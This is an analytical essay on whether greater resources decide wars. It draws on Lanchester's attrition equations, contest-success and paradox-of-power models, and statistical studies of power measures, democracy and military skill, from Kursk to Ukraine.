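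Under the square law, the Japanese at Iwo Jima were five times as lethal as the Americans, but under the linear law the two sides were almost exactly equal, since each lost about 21,000 men. So we can't use Iwo Jima to measure how much quality it takes to make up for numbers, even though both laws fit the battle well.

Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle because the defenders could not retreat, and neither side switched between attack and defence or carried out a decisive flanking move.

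### Battles with records from both sides

Better data came from the Ardennes, where Germany launched its last big offensive in the west in December 1944, and from Kursk, where German and Soviet tank armies fought in July 1943. Researchers compiled daily figures for both sides of each. To avoid choosing between the laws in advance, Jerome Bracken proposed a more general equation in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bA*^*u* *B*^*v*

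with a matching equation for B. The exponent *v* sets how strongly A's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and *u* how strongly they depend on A's own. The square law has *v* = 1 and *u* = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. Strength then grows with numbers raised to the power 1 + *v* − *u*.

Bracken found that a law close to the linear one fitted the Ardennes best, with an advantage for the attacking side. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, then used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties and concluded that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. According to Stymfal's summary, Fricker's best equation had *v* = 0, so an army's losses depended only on its own size. That is hard to reconcile with the view that big armies win by inflicting more losses.

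Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes reported in 2004 that none of Lanchester's basic laws fitted the battles of Kursk or the Ardennes well, and that none was consistently better than the others. Lucas and John Dinges found that the linear law fitted Kursk best when they counted only the units that were fighting and divided the battle into phases.

The daily tank figures in Das (2019), *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, show why any such law would fit poorly. The Soviets lost 414 tanks on 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, but only 27 four days later. The table gives almost the same number of tanks on hand for both days, with 977 and 985 on the Soviet side and 500 and 495 on the German. Even if those are evening counts, the Germans had only about a third more tanks going into the first day than into the second. An equation that uses only the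 size of the forces can't explain a fifteenfold difference in losses, because the difference came from how hard the two sides were fighting.

A modeller can deal with this by letting lethality change during the battle. With one set of coefficients for all 14 days, Das's method gets an R² of 0.71, and dividing the battle into a few phases raises it to 0.82. Giving every day its own coefficients makes the fit perfect, but it takes 102 coefficients to reproduce 28 daily loss figures. Das also tested the models on days left out of the fitting and found little improvement beyond five phases.

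Predicting losses is a stricter test of a model than fitting it to them afterwards. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) forecast each day's strength at Kursk and Iwo Jima using only data from earlier days. They scored the forecasts on daily losses, where an R² of zero is no better than always guessing the average. The square law scored between 0.57 and 0.93 at Iwo Jima, depending on how much past data they used. At Kursk all its scores were negative, and the lowest was about −10, for the German army.

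Their own model, which borrows a principle from physics, did better, scoring about 0.98 for the Germans at Kursk and between 0.24 and 0.37 for the Soviets. It forecasts each army's strength from that army's own recent losses. This may help a staff officer plan replacements, but the model leaves out the enemy's numbers, so we can't use it to determine whether the larger army wins.

Larger collections of battles also fit the square law poorly. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles gave *v* = 0.45 and *u* = 0.75. Strength would then grow with numbers raised to the power 0.7, so each extra soldier would add less than the one before.

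| Law | *v* | *u* | Survivors when 100 fight 80 | Lethality needed to match three times the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 60 | 9 times |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 20 | 3 times |
| Hartley's fit | 0.45 | 0.75 | 6 | 2.2 times |

Hartley's figures are an average over very different battles, so they are no use for predicting any particular one. MacKay notes that the best exponents vary enormously from one battle to the next. Hartley and Robert Helmbold also tested the square law on the American advance from Inchon to Seoul in 1950. It did not fit, even after they split the campaign into three parts. They concluded that the law was neither proved nor disproved for warfare in general.

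Helmbold tried another approach with battles going back to 1600. He calculated one side's advantage over the other from the share of its force that each had lost by the end of the battle. The side with the advantage usually won, and the ratio of the opening forces predicted the winner less well. However, Helmbold's measure is only available after the battle, and low losses may be a result of winning as much as a cause. If Collins is right that most casualties come after an army has broken, the winner will usually have lost a smaller share whatever decided the battle.

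### The war in Ukraine

Commentators have used the two halves of the production model to make opposite predictions about the war in Ukraine. In January 2023 the economist Paul Krugman argued that Ukraine had the advantage, because the United States and the European Union had a combined output of about $40 trillion a year against Russia's $2 trillion. In the same month Scott Ritter, a former American intelligence officer, argued that Russia had the advantage, because Ukraine was losing soldiers and equipment faster than it could replace them.

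*Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model* (Turchin, 2023) presents a model that can produce either outcome. Each side's weapons production rises to a limit set by its economy and adds to a stockpile. Each day the army fires a fixed share of the stockpile, causing enemy casualties in proportion to the amount fired. Recruits replace the casualties until few people are left to recruit. Turchin published the model and the plan for testing it in advance, so that he could not adjust them once he knew who had won.

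The plan needs an estimate of the battle deaths at which a country gives up. For long wars with heavy losses since the American Civil War, Turchin calculated the losing side's battle deaths as a share of its population, or both sides' if the war ended in stalemate. The median was 2.65 percent, which suggests a limit of between 500,000 and a million deaths for Ukraine and between 3 and 4 million for Russia. But there were only nine cases, ranging from 0.6 percent for South Korea in the Korean War to 4.4 percent for Germany in the Second World War, so the limit for any one country is very uncertain.

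Turchin ran the model with rough figures from the first year and a half of the war. Russia was firing about 20,000 shells a day and Ukraine about 5,000, and Turchin assumed that 30 shells caused one casualty on either side. In the model, Ukraine reached its limit long before Russia. Turchin warned that this was not a forecast, because some of the sources were anonymous or partisan, and drones were already taking over part of artillery's role.

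The shell figures are a problem for the resource-scale claim even if they are only roughly right. America and Europe together had raised production from 30,000 shells a month to 180,000, while Russia had started at 150,000 and tripled or quadrupled that. The side with twenty times the economic output was making less than half as many shells. In the production model, *p* stands for weapons that reach the front, so a large economy that has not switched to making them has a small *p*. The shortfall could have been temporary, so Krugman's argument might still hold in a war long enough for the richer countries to build the factories.

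In *Analyzing Russia–Ukraine War Patterns Based on Lanchester Model Using SINDy Algorithm*, Chung and Jeong (2024) started instead with the armoured vehicles that photographs and videos showed as lost between February 2022 and September 2023. They used an algorithm to search for equations that reproduced the pattern of losses. No single set of equations seemed likely to work for all 579 days, so they divided the war into six periods and fitted each one separately.

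In every period the algorithm kept only simple terms and dropped the products of the two sides' losses. This is weak evidence against the linear law, in which the two sides' numbers multiply each other, because the algorithm discards any coefficient below 0.0005. When losses run into the thousands, the product of two of them can matter a great deal even with a much smaller coefficient. Chung and Jeong also did not know how many vehicles either army had at the start. Their equations describe how losses changed over time, but can't separate the effect of having more vehicles from that of having better ones.

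### What the equations count

Suppose an army has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank is as lethal as 30 soldiers. Analysts commonly count the tanks as 600 soldiers and put 1,600 into the square law. In 1987 Thomas Homer-Dixon criticised this kind of shortcut as a common misapplication of the law. The shortcut squares the tanks' quality as well as their number, when only the number should be squared.

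John Lepingwell pointed out in the same year that Lanchester had made a mistake about mixed forces. MacKay gives the correct rule, which is to multiply the total number of units by their combined lethality. For the army above, that gives 1,020 × 1,600, the strength of about 1,280 ordinary soldiers. The shortcut therefore overstates the army's strength by a quarter, and the error favours whichever side has a few excellent weapons.

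The shortcut can be defended, because MacKay's rule assumes that a tank is as easy to destroy as a soldier. If a tank were 30 times as lethal and also 30 times as hard to destroy, it would be worth 30 soldiers. MacKay shows that regrouping soldiers into larger units doesn't change who wins, as long as lethality and toughness change together. An analyst who weights tanks and guns therefore needs to justify the weights for both lethality and toughness. Better weights don't make the laws fit Kursk well, however. Dinges searched for the best-fitting weights for that battle, and Stymfal reports that they barely improved the fit.

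It is also unclear whether to count people who don't shoot, such as cooks and mechanics. MacKay works out a simple case in which each fighter's lethality rises in proportion to the number of support troops per fighter. The army is then strongest when half of it is in support, and removing those troops would weaken it.

MacKay defends the equations mainly by arguing that nobody should expect them to fit the battles with good records. The equations describe a battle in which everyone fights continuously, which gives officers little chance to write down daily losses. Where the records are good, the fighting was more likely a series of small engagements. Bracken similarly expects the linear law to hold when the side with more troops overall doesn't usually outnumber its opponent in each local fight. MacKay thinks the equations are still worth teaching because they make officers think about the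 conditions under which they fight.

This is a fair defence of the equations as a teaching tool, but it doesn't make them evidence that the side with more resources wins. If the square law holds only in battles that nobody can measure, a government can't rely on it to predict who will win. The law also doesn't cover missile combat, because missiles arrive in bursts that the defender may shoot down. Analysts use separate "salvo" equations for that.

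A better reply for a supporter of the claim is that the exact law matters little when technology is equal, because the larger of two equally lethal forces wins under the square law, the linear law and Hartley's fit. The exponent affects who wins only when one side is more lethal than the other.

But armies with equal technology may not be equally lethal. Lanchester's coefficients cover everything that affects how fast a unit destroys enemies, including training, cover, scouting and orders. A state cannot get these by copying a weapon's design. At Kursk the Soviets had between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many tanks as the Germans, yet over 14 days they lost 2,276 tanks while the Germans lost 1,229. Under the square law, Engel's method applied to these figures implies that a German tank was about 4.4 times as lethal as a Soviet one. Some of that difference came from better guns and armour, and some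 from weapons other than tanks, but the crews and how they fought also mattered.

The Soviets still held Kursk, as they should have under the square law. Their 2.4 to 1 advantage in tanks on the first day would have multiplied their fighting strength by 5.9 under that law, but by only 1.9 under Hartley's exponent. An army with twice its enemy's numbers can be up to four times less lethal per soldier without losing if the square law holds, but only about 1.6 times less if Hartley's average is nearer the truth.

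## How much success extra resources buy over a whole war

Lanchester's equations start with armies that already exist. A government also has to decide how much of its wealth to turn into an army. Economists study this decision with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the effort each puts into fighting. If the two sides put in *A* and *B*, the most common version gives the first side a chance of

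*A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures the decisiveness of the conflict. A side that makes twice its enemy's effort wins 67 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 80 percent at *m* = 2, and 97 percent at *m* = 5.

This exponent differs from those in Lanchester's laws, which leave no room for luck. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Hirshleifer treats those laws as the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

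If states turn their resources into effort at the same rate, more resources raise the odds of winning whenever *m* is above zero. This is the mildest version of the resource-scale claim. The strongest version, that resources determine the outcome, holds only if *m* is very large. Even at *m* = 5, a side with 20 percent more resources loses more than a quarter of the time.

### What makes a war decisive

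One way to derive the formula is to multiply each side's effort by a random factor and let the higher result win. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe *m* as a measure of how little this randomness affects the outcome. When *m* is close to zero, the outcome is nearly random, however strong the two sides are. Anything that makes the outcome of fighting more random lowers *m*.

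Extra resources can raise a side's chance of winning a whole war more than its chance of winning any one battle, because some of the luck averages out. Suppose a side with twice the resources has a 67 percent chance in each battle, and the first side to win three battles wins the war. The stronger side then wins the war 79 percent of the time, as if *m* had risen from 1 to about 1.9. But this is only true if the battles are independent. A state that loses its army or its capital in the first battle may not be able to fight another.

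Weapons can also change *m*. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch suggest in *The Strategy of Conquest* (2017) that *m* is large when army size decides wars, and that nuclear weapons push it below 1 by making a state's resource base matter less. At *m* = 0.5, a side that puts in twice the effort wins only 59 percent of the time.

Nobody knows what *m* is for a modern war. In a later version of their paper, Dziubiński and colleagues say they could not find clear evidence, so they use Clausewitz's two-to-one rule, which would put *m* at 4 or more, though for battles rather than whole wars. Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates such formulas from real fighting. One difficulty is that effort depends partly on how the war is going. A side that is clearly winning may hold troops back and one that is clearly losing may give up, so the final totals don't show what either was ready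 to commit.

The formula itself may also be wrong for some wars. It depends only on the ratio of efforts, so 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*B* − *A*))).

In the difference version with *k* = 0.04, the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning when it has 20 units of resources against 10, and a 98 percent chance when it has 200 against 100. Hirshleifer expected the ratio version to suit open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. He expected the difference version to suit wars where there are places to hide, information is poor and the victors are tired.

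The two versions also differ on surrender. Under the ratio version, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an enemy that spends anything, so some resistance is always better than none. Under the difference version, giving up can make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and still keeps 7 percent of the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that the difference version can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that better weapons bring about conflict more often than they end it.

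### The paradox of power

All these odds depend on effort, and a rich state may choose not to use its full advantage. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often improve their position against richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a simple version of the argument. Suppose one state has 200 units of resources and the other has 100. Each divides its units between arms and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the winner takes the whole pool. If they spend *A* and *B* on arms, the pool is 300 − *A* − *B*. At *m* = 1, the richer state can expect to get

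*A*/(*A* + *B*) × (300 − *A* − *B*) = 300*A*/(*A* + *B*) − *A*.

It should keep buying arms until one more unit raises the first term by exactly one, which happens when

300*B*/(*A* + *B*)² = 1.

For the poorer state, the same reasoning gives 300*A*/(*A* + *B*)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if *A* = *B*, and then 300/(4*A*) = 1, so each state spends 75 on arms.

The two states therefore have equal chances, although one is twice as rich. They have spent half of their combined resources on arms, and each can expect to get 75 of the 150 units left. If the richer state spent 125 units on arms, its chance would rise to 62.5 percent, but it would be worse off, because only 100 units would be left and it could expect to get 62.5 of them.

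This tie lasts only while the poorer state has enough resources to match the richer one's spending on arms. At *m* = 1, each state wants to spend a quarter of their combined resources on arms, so a state with less than a quarter of the total can't keep up. At *m* = 2, each wants to spend a third, so the state with 100 units would have to put everything it has into arms to stay level.

Suppose instead that the two states have 250 and 50 units. The poorer one now spends all 50 on arms, and the richer one chooses whatever amount gives it the most to consume.

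| *m* | Richer state's spending on arms | Its chance of winning | Its chance if both spent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 59% | 83% |
| 2 | 85 | 74% | 96% |
| 3 | 85 | 83% | 99% |
| 5 | 79 | 91% | almost 100% |

With five times the resources, the richer state wins only 59 percent of the time at *m* = 1, and the poorer state can expect 72 units, more than it started with. The richer state starts with 83 percent of the resources and can expect a larger share of the pool only when *m* is above about 3. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough.

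*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the idea in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for it. The results make it more plausible that people reason this way about money, but they are weaker evidence about governments that fear conquest.

### What the paradox assumes

This argument relies heavily on the common pool, which gives the poorer state a chance to win what the richer one produces and means that the richer state shrinks its own prize whenever it builds another tank. Few wars put everything a rich country makes at risk. But the two states can still tie without a common pool. If they fight over a province worth 100 to each of them, each spends 25 at *m* = 1, as long as both can afford it. If the province is worth twice as much to the richer state, that state spends twice as much as its rival and wins 67 percent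 of the time.

The more important assumption is that the richer state would rather consume than win. A government that expects defeat to end its existence has little reason to save resources for consumption. If both states in the first example spent everything on arms, the richer one would have 200 against 100, and its chance of winning would return to 67 percent at *m* = 1 and 97 percent at *m* = 5. A defender of the resource-scale claim can therefore accept the paradox for limited wars but deny that it applies to wars for survival.

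Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the model assumes states don't mind risk and that neither state's production makes the other's more valuable. If either assumption fails, the richer state has better odds than the poorer one. The model also assumes that the two states are equally good at producing goods. If one could make twice as many goods from the same resources but no more arms, it would give up more goods for each weapon, and its chance of winning at *m* = 1 would fall to 41 percent. Technological parity removes this disadvantage, so it should help a state that is rich because it is productive.

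The two states may not fight even when their odds are equal. If war would destroy a fifth of the 150-unit pool, each could expect 60 units from fighting and 75 from an even split. Both still need their arms, because a state that disarmed would get worse terms. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a state may prefer to fight if it cares enough about the future, since a victory now can weaken its rival for years. For such a state, spending on arms is partly an investment, which changes the trade-off between consumption and victory.

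### When there are many rivals

In Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch's model, each ruler owns a kingdom and wants only to gain as many resources as possible. The model picks rulers at random, and each can stay at peace or attack one neighbour after another. Rulers fight with all their resources, and the winner takes over the loser's kingdom, including its borders with other kingdoms.

A richer ruler gains from war on average if *m* is above 1 and loses if it is below 1. Suppose a ruler with 200 units fights one with 100. At *m* = 2, the richer ruler has an 80 percent chance of ending up with all 300, so the expected holding is 240 units. At *m* = 0.5, the richer ruler can expect only 176 and the poorer one 124. At *m* = 1, both can expect what they already have. The authors call a technology of war "rich rewarding" if the richer side gains on average and "poor rewarding" if the poorer side does.

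The same threshold determines whether it is better to attack now or wait. Suppose three rulers have 100 units each and *m* = 2. A ruler who attacks the other two in turn has a 50 percent chance of winning the first war and an 80 percent chance of winning the second, or 40 percent overall. A ruler who waits for the other two to fight each other then faces a winner with 200 units and has a 20 percent chance. At *m* = 0.5, waiting is better, with a 41 percent chance compared with 29 percent for attacking.

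When *m* is above 1, a ruler should also attack weaker neighbours before stronger ones. At *m* = 2, a ruler with 100 units whose neighbours have 50 and 150 has a 40 percent chance of beating both if it starts with the weaker, and a 30 percent chance if it starts with the stronger. When *m* is below 1, it should start with the stronger. Geography can change this order, because a ruler may have to go through a strong neighbour to reach several weak ones.

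With three or more rulers and *m* above 1, every ruler attacks as soon as it can, and the wars continue until one ruler owns everything. The richest ruler can always find a series of wars in which it has the advantage, so it won't stay at peace. The others know this and will face bigger enemies if they wait, so even the poorest ruler attacks, although it will probably lose. This happens on any map where all the kingdoms are connected, directly or through others.

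But the kingdom that starts with the most resources may not end up with everything. Suppose three kingdoms have 100, 90 and 60 units, all border one another, and the larger side almost always wins. If the richest kingdom moves first, it conquers the poorest and then the middle one. If the middle kingdom moves first, it conquers the poorest and then has 150 units to use against the richest kingdom's 100. If the poorest kingdom moves first, its best chance is to attack the middle one, but it almost certainly loses, and the middle kingdom again ends up with 150 units. The richest kingdom therefore wins only about a third of the time, and the middle one about two-thirds.

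So even if the richer side wins every war, the ruler who starts out richest may not win in the end. The richest ruler is safer if it starts with more than half of all resources, because no rival can then outgrow it by conquering the others. It also did better in the paper's examples with ten kingdoms when rulers could make only one attack per turn, which gave others time to respond.

When *m* is below 1, peace can last. A poorer ruler would gain from a single war with a richer one, but it may hold back if that war would set off a series of others. In the paper's calculations for random maps of ten kingdoms, peace was more common when the kingdoms had similar resources. But if one ruler is rich enough, its kingdom is worth so much that the others fight over it, and again one ruler ends up with everything.

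Hirshleifer reached a similar conclusion in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), where the contestants also have to divide their effort between production and fighting. He defined anarchy as a system in which everyone can seize and defend resources without any authority above them. He found that it lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low *m*) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless disorder he called "amorphy". *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2011) models evolution through conflict and also finds a tendency towards a single dominant state, provided that outsiders have little influence.

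If conquest is gradual, one ruler may end up with everything even when *m* is low. In a 2019 version of their paper, Dziubiński and colleagues let the winner of a war take only part of the loser's territory. A ruler that has expanded is then harder to eliminate in one defeat, so it has more reason to keep fighting, and in the model one ruler ends up with everything whether *m* is above or below 1. They compare their results with the rise of Qin, whose reforms greatly increased its resources before it rapidly conquered the other Chinese states. Qin fits the model well, but it is only one case, and they picked it because it ended in an empire.

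The basic model also assumes that war destroys nothing. If war does destroy resources, even a much stronger ruler may prefer peace. The ruler with 200 units could expect 240 from attacking the one with 100 at *m* = 2, but the attack is not worthwhile if war destroys more than a sixth of their combined resources. Very small neighbours can also be safe, because conquering them gains too little. Suppose a small kingdom lies between two larger ones with 10 and 9 units, war destroys a fifth of the combined resources, and *m* = 16. If the small kingdom has less than about 1.8 units, nobody attacks. If the two larger kingdoms shared a border, the one with 10 units would attack the other at once.

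## What statistics on past wars say about size and skill

The contest models don't give a value for the decisiveness of war, and the obvious way to estimate it is to count how often the stronger side won past wars. Researchers have lists of wars between states going back to 1816, but they also need a measure of each side's strength, and the answer depends on which measure they use.

### Three measures of power

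Most studies use the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC, from the Correlates of War project, which collects historical data on conflict. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state's score is its average share of the world total across these components, so a state with a tenth of each scores 0.1.

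An average can make very different states look alike. Suppose one state has 30 percent of the world's people, 20 percent of its city-dwellers and 20 percent of its soldiers, but only 1 percent of its steel and 2 percent each of its energy use and military spending. Another has 3 percent of the people, 6 percent of the city-dwellers and 5 percent of the soldiers, but 25 percent of the steel, 20 percent of the energy use and 16 percent of the spending. Both score 0.125 on the index. The index also combines a state's resource base (steel, energy and people) with resources it has already converted to military use (soldiers and military budgets), although the two are separate in the resource-scale claim.

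Gross domestic product (GDP) is simpler, but it counts the output of a billion subsistence farmers the same as equal output from a smaller industrial country. The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks this overrates populous countries, because they spend much of their output feeding and policing their own people. He suggests multiplying GDP by GDP per person. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book on American power, he uses GDP per person as a stand-in for military efficiency.

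The choice matters a great deal for the United States and China. These are the figures for 2012, with GDP at market exchange rates:

| Measure | United States | China | Which is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.139 | 0.218 | China, by 1.6 times |
| GDP | $16.3 trillion | $8.5 trillion | United States, by 1.9 times |
| GDP × GDP per person | – | – | United States, by about 16 times |

Adjusting GDP for China's lower prices reduces the last ratio to five or six, which is still far from the CINC result.

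Beckley's measure equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have equal output, the one with half the people therefore counts as twice as strong. This gives odd results for small, rich countries. At 2012 exchange rates, Norway comes out about twenty times as strong as India, and nobody thinks Norway could have beaten India in a war.

"Surplus domestic product", which the textbook chapter also describes, is a milder correction. It subtracts from GDP the minimum needed to keep the population alive. If two states each produce 100 units, one that needs 60 for subsistence has 40 left for everything else, including war, while one that needs 10 has 90 left.

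The chapter finds that all these measures are strongly correlated and that the choice between them rarely makes much difference to a study. Sensible measures agree on which country is ahead in most pairs, such as the United States and Fiji. They disagree when a populous, poor state faces a smaller, rich one, which is when a government would most want to know which measure is right.

### How often the stronger side wins

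The great powers have fought one another too rarely to conclude much from their record. Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, found that the state with higher military spending won only six of their nine conflicts in the previous 160 years. He calls the relationship between outcomes and pre-war spending or army size "blurry to say the least".

Six out of nine is 67 percent, but a fair coin tossed nine times would land heads at least six times in a quarter of trials. The result is compatible with any true rate from about 30 to 93 percent. If the bigger spender typically had a two-to-one advantage, a decisiveness (*m*) of 1 and a decisiveness of 3 would both be consistent with the result.

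Ludvík's result seems to contradict Kennedy's "always" because Kennedy counted what each side and its allies mobilised during a war. Pre-war budgets are a better guide for a government deciding whether to fight, because it can look up its rival's budget but can't know how much that rival will mobilise.

A much larger sample comes from militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The usual measure of relative power compares the two sides' CINC scores. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found this measure "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how these disputes end.

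They then gave the six components to machine-learning algorithms without averaging them first. The algorithms learned from past disputes which combinations went with victory. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score is the estimated chance that one state would win if it fought another. It predicted outcomes about ten times better than the CINC comparison.

The raw data on size contain useful information, and averaging them loses much of it. An algorithm can learn, for example, that extra soldiers help less when a country has no steel to arm them. But ten times a very small improvement over guessing may still be modest. Most disputes also end without a clear winner, so an algorithm has to predict whether there will be a stalemate as well as which side would win. The algorithms had no data on training or leadership, so their success can't show that resources predict victory better than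 skill does.

The learned score also includes military spending and personnel, so it partly measures conversion. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tried to measure conversion more directly in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the taxes a government collected with the amount expected from an economy of its type, then multiplied its national output by that ratio. A state that produces 200 units but collects only half the expected tax counts as 100. One that produces 120 but collects a fifth more than expected counts as 144, so it ranks as the stronger of the two.

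Organski and Kugler found that total output was a reasonable guide to who won the major wars among developed countries, whose governments were about equally good at raising taxes. It failed in wars such as Vietnam, where at least one side was much less developed. Their index, which adjusts output for how well each government raises taxes, picked the winners that output alone had missed. This supports the premise that rivals convert resources at similar rates, but only for rivals at a similar level of development. The evidence is limited because there were few wars to test, and Organski and Kugler knew who had won when they built the index.

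They also found that the losers of major wars usually returned to their old path of economic growth within about 20 years. If a defeated state keeps its territory and people, its rival's victory may not change the balance of resources for long.

Alliances make it harder to tell which side is bigger. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) argues that a coalition is weaker than the sum of its members, because each has a reason to leave the fighting to the others. If three allies with 50 units each commit only 60 percent, they field 90 units and are weaker than a single state that commits 100. The study estimated such effects from data on how international disputes escalated and ended. It found that a country's population and economy mattered most to its military effectiveness, and its type of government mattered less. This is some of the best support for the claim that resources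 are the best single predictor of who wins, although the estimates depend on the study's model of how states bargain and fight.

### Democracy or development?

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found that democracies had won about 80 percent of their wars. Democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, while dictatorships won 60 percent of theirs. When another state attacked them, democracies won 63 percent of the time and dictatorships 34 percent. During the Cold War, many people in the West had doubted that democracies could fight well. Reiter, in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, recalls the fear that the United States would lose to the Soviet Union as Athens had lost to Sparta.

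The 93 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because democracies started only about fifteen of the wars, and two more defeats would have lowered it to 80 percent. Reiter and Stam also accounted for other influences in their statistical analysis, and found that strategy, terrain and material capability all affected who won. This is consistent with the mildest version of the resource-scale claim, that more resources raise the odds of winning, but it also means that a state could lose some of its advantage by choosing a bad plan.

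Reiter and Stam give two explanations for democracies' record in war. Elected leaders fear losing office after a defeat, so they start only wars they expect to win. Soldiers from democracies may also fight better, with more initiative and better leadership. Only the second explanation would mean that democracies convert resources into force better than other states do.

Beckley offered a third explanation, that democracies tend to be rich. Studies that credited military success to democracy, Western culture, education or good relations between generals and politicians had mostly left out economic development, although the same countries tended to have all of these things. Beckley examined hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that the more developed side consistently outfought the less developed one. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that when he compared countries with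 the same GDP per person, democracy and culture no longer explained the differences in military power, and democracy even seemed to make countries weaker.

In later work, Beckley found that his combined measure identified the winners of wars and disputes better than either GDP or CINC. A country's total output indicates how much it can spend on war, and its output per person gives some indication of how well it will spend that money.

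This is good evidence against predicting the winner from a simple count of people and steel, but it is ambiguous about rivals with equal technology. A developed country has better weapons, better-educated officers, better roads and more reliable repair shops. If it won mainly because of its weapons, equal technology would remove the advantage, and the side with more total resources should win more often. If it won mainly because of its people and organisation, much of the advantage could remain. GDP per person can't separate these two explanations, so we need evidence from armies that had similar weapons and used them differently.

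### Skill with the same weapons

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known case for skill in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that modern firepower is so lethal that an army survives only by making itself hard to hit. Attackers have to move in small groups from cover to cover while other troops and artillery keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders have to spread out, dig in, arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves for a breakthrough. Biddle called these methods the "modern system", and he used the term "force employment" for the way an army uses its troops and weapons.

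An attacker with twice as many guns can destroy roughly twice as many exposed defenders. But if only a twentieth of the defenders are visible at any moment, most of the extra shells hit empty ground. Biddle therefore expects numbers and technology to matter most against an army that hasn't mastered the modern system. If both armies have mastered it, he expects a richer attacker to gain ground slowly and with heavy losses.

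One of Biddle's main cases is the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through British lines with much the same weapons that had failed to break the deadlock for three years. Another is the Gulf War of 1991, in which American forces destroyed Iraqi armour with very few losses. Even the Marines, who advanced largely with M60 tanks of a design about thirty years old, lost very few, although many analysts credited the American success to superior tanks and sensors. Biddle used a computer simulation of one of the war's tank battles to vary the two sides' skill and equipment separately. When the simulated Iraqis posted proper lookouts and dug their tanks in correctly, American losses rose sharply, although neither side's tanks had changed.

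A simulation can only reflect what its designers believe about combat, and a few chosen battles can't show how often skill outweighs numbers. Biddle also tested his theory on larger collections of wars and battles, but he couldn't observe force employment directly and had to infer it from other characteristics. The results for territory gained were mixed. According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle later considered it plausible to predict military outcomes from numbers, technology or force employment, but thought none of the three approaches was "empirically proven". He judged that predictions from force employment also had a poor record.

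Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel who became a military historian, tried to measure skill. His model predicted the result of a battle from each side's troops, weapons, terrain and posture. If an army repeatedly did better than predicted, he attributed the difference to its combat effectiveness. From engagements in 1943 and 1944, he estimated that German ground troops were about 20 percent more effective than the British and Americans they fought. Man for man, the Germans inflicted casualties at a rate about 50 percent higher than they suffered.

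The two figures are roughly consistent under Lanchester's square law, in which destroying enemies 50 percent faster is worth as much as having 22 percent more troops. An opponent with twice the numbers could easily overcome that advantage. Dupuy's estimates for the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 were much higher, at about two to one in Israel's favour, which is enough to cancel a two-to-one advantage in resources.

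Dupuy's method counts anything missing from the model as skill. If he scored German machine guns too low, for example, the model would make the soldiers who fired them look better than they were. In 1986 the American officer and historian John Sloan Brown objected that Dupuy's sample contained too many of Germany's best divisions, and argued that the German advantage disappeared in a fairer comparison. Collections of battles like Dupuy's are rarely random samples, because historians write most about the armies and campaigns that interest them.

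Even if Dupuy was right, the resource-scale claim can reasonably be defended, because skill depends partly on resources. Training uses fuel, ammunition and the time of people who could be working in factories, and a large army can keep more of its soldiers away from the front to learn. A long war also gives the side with more resources time to improve.

But money doesn't automatically buy skill. Collins notes that the American army is known for the initiative of its sergeants and junior officers, as the German army was in both world wars. Many armies in poorer countries are weak at this level because their soldiers defer too much to superiors. A ruler who fears a coup may even prefer officers who wait for orders, and buying more tanks wouldn't change that. Equally equipped armies can therefore still differ greatly in how well they turn resources into fighting power, unless skill becomes as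 easy to copy as weapons, as AI might eventually allow.

### The weaker states that gave in without fighting

All these statistics tend to understate the advantage of having more resources, because they include only disputes that led to war. A state that expects to lose may give up the disputed territory or pay what its rival demands, so no war appears in the data. The wars that do happen are mostly ones in which the weaker side had some reason to hope, such as a good army, difficult terrain or a promising ally.

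Suppose a stronger state makes demands on a weaker one in 100 crises. The weaker state concedes in 60 and fights in the other 40, and the stronger state wins 24 of those wars. A study of wars alone would find that the stronger side won 60 percent of the time, although it prevailed in 84 percent of all the crises. Resources would have mattered much more than the war record suggests.

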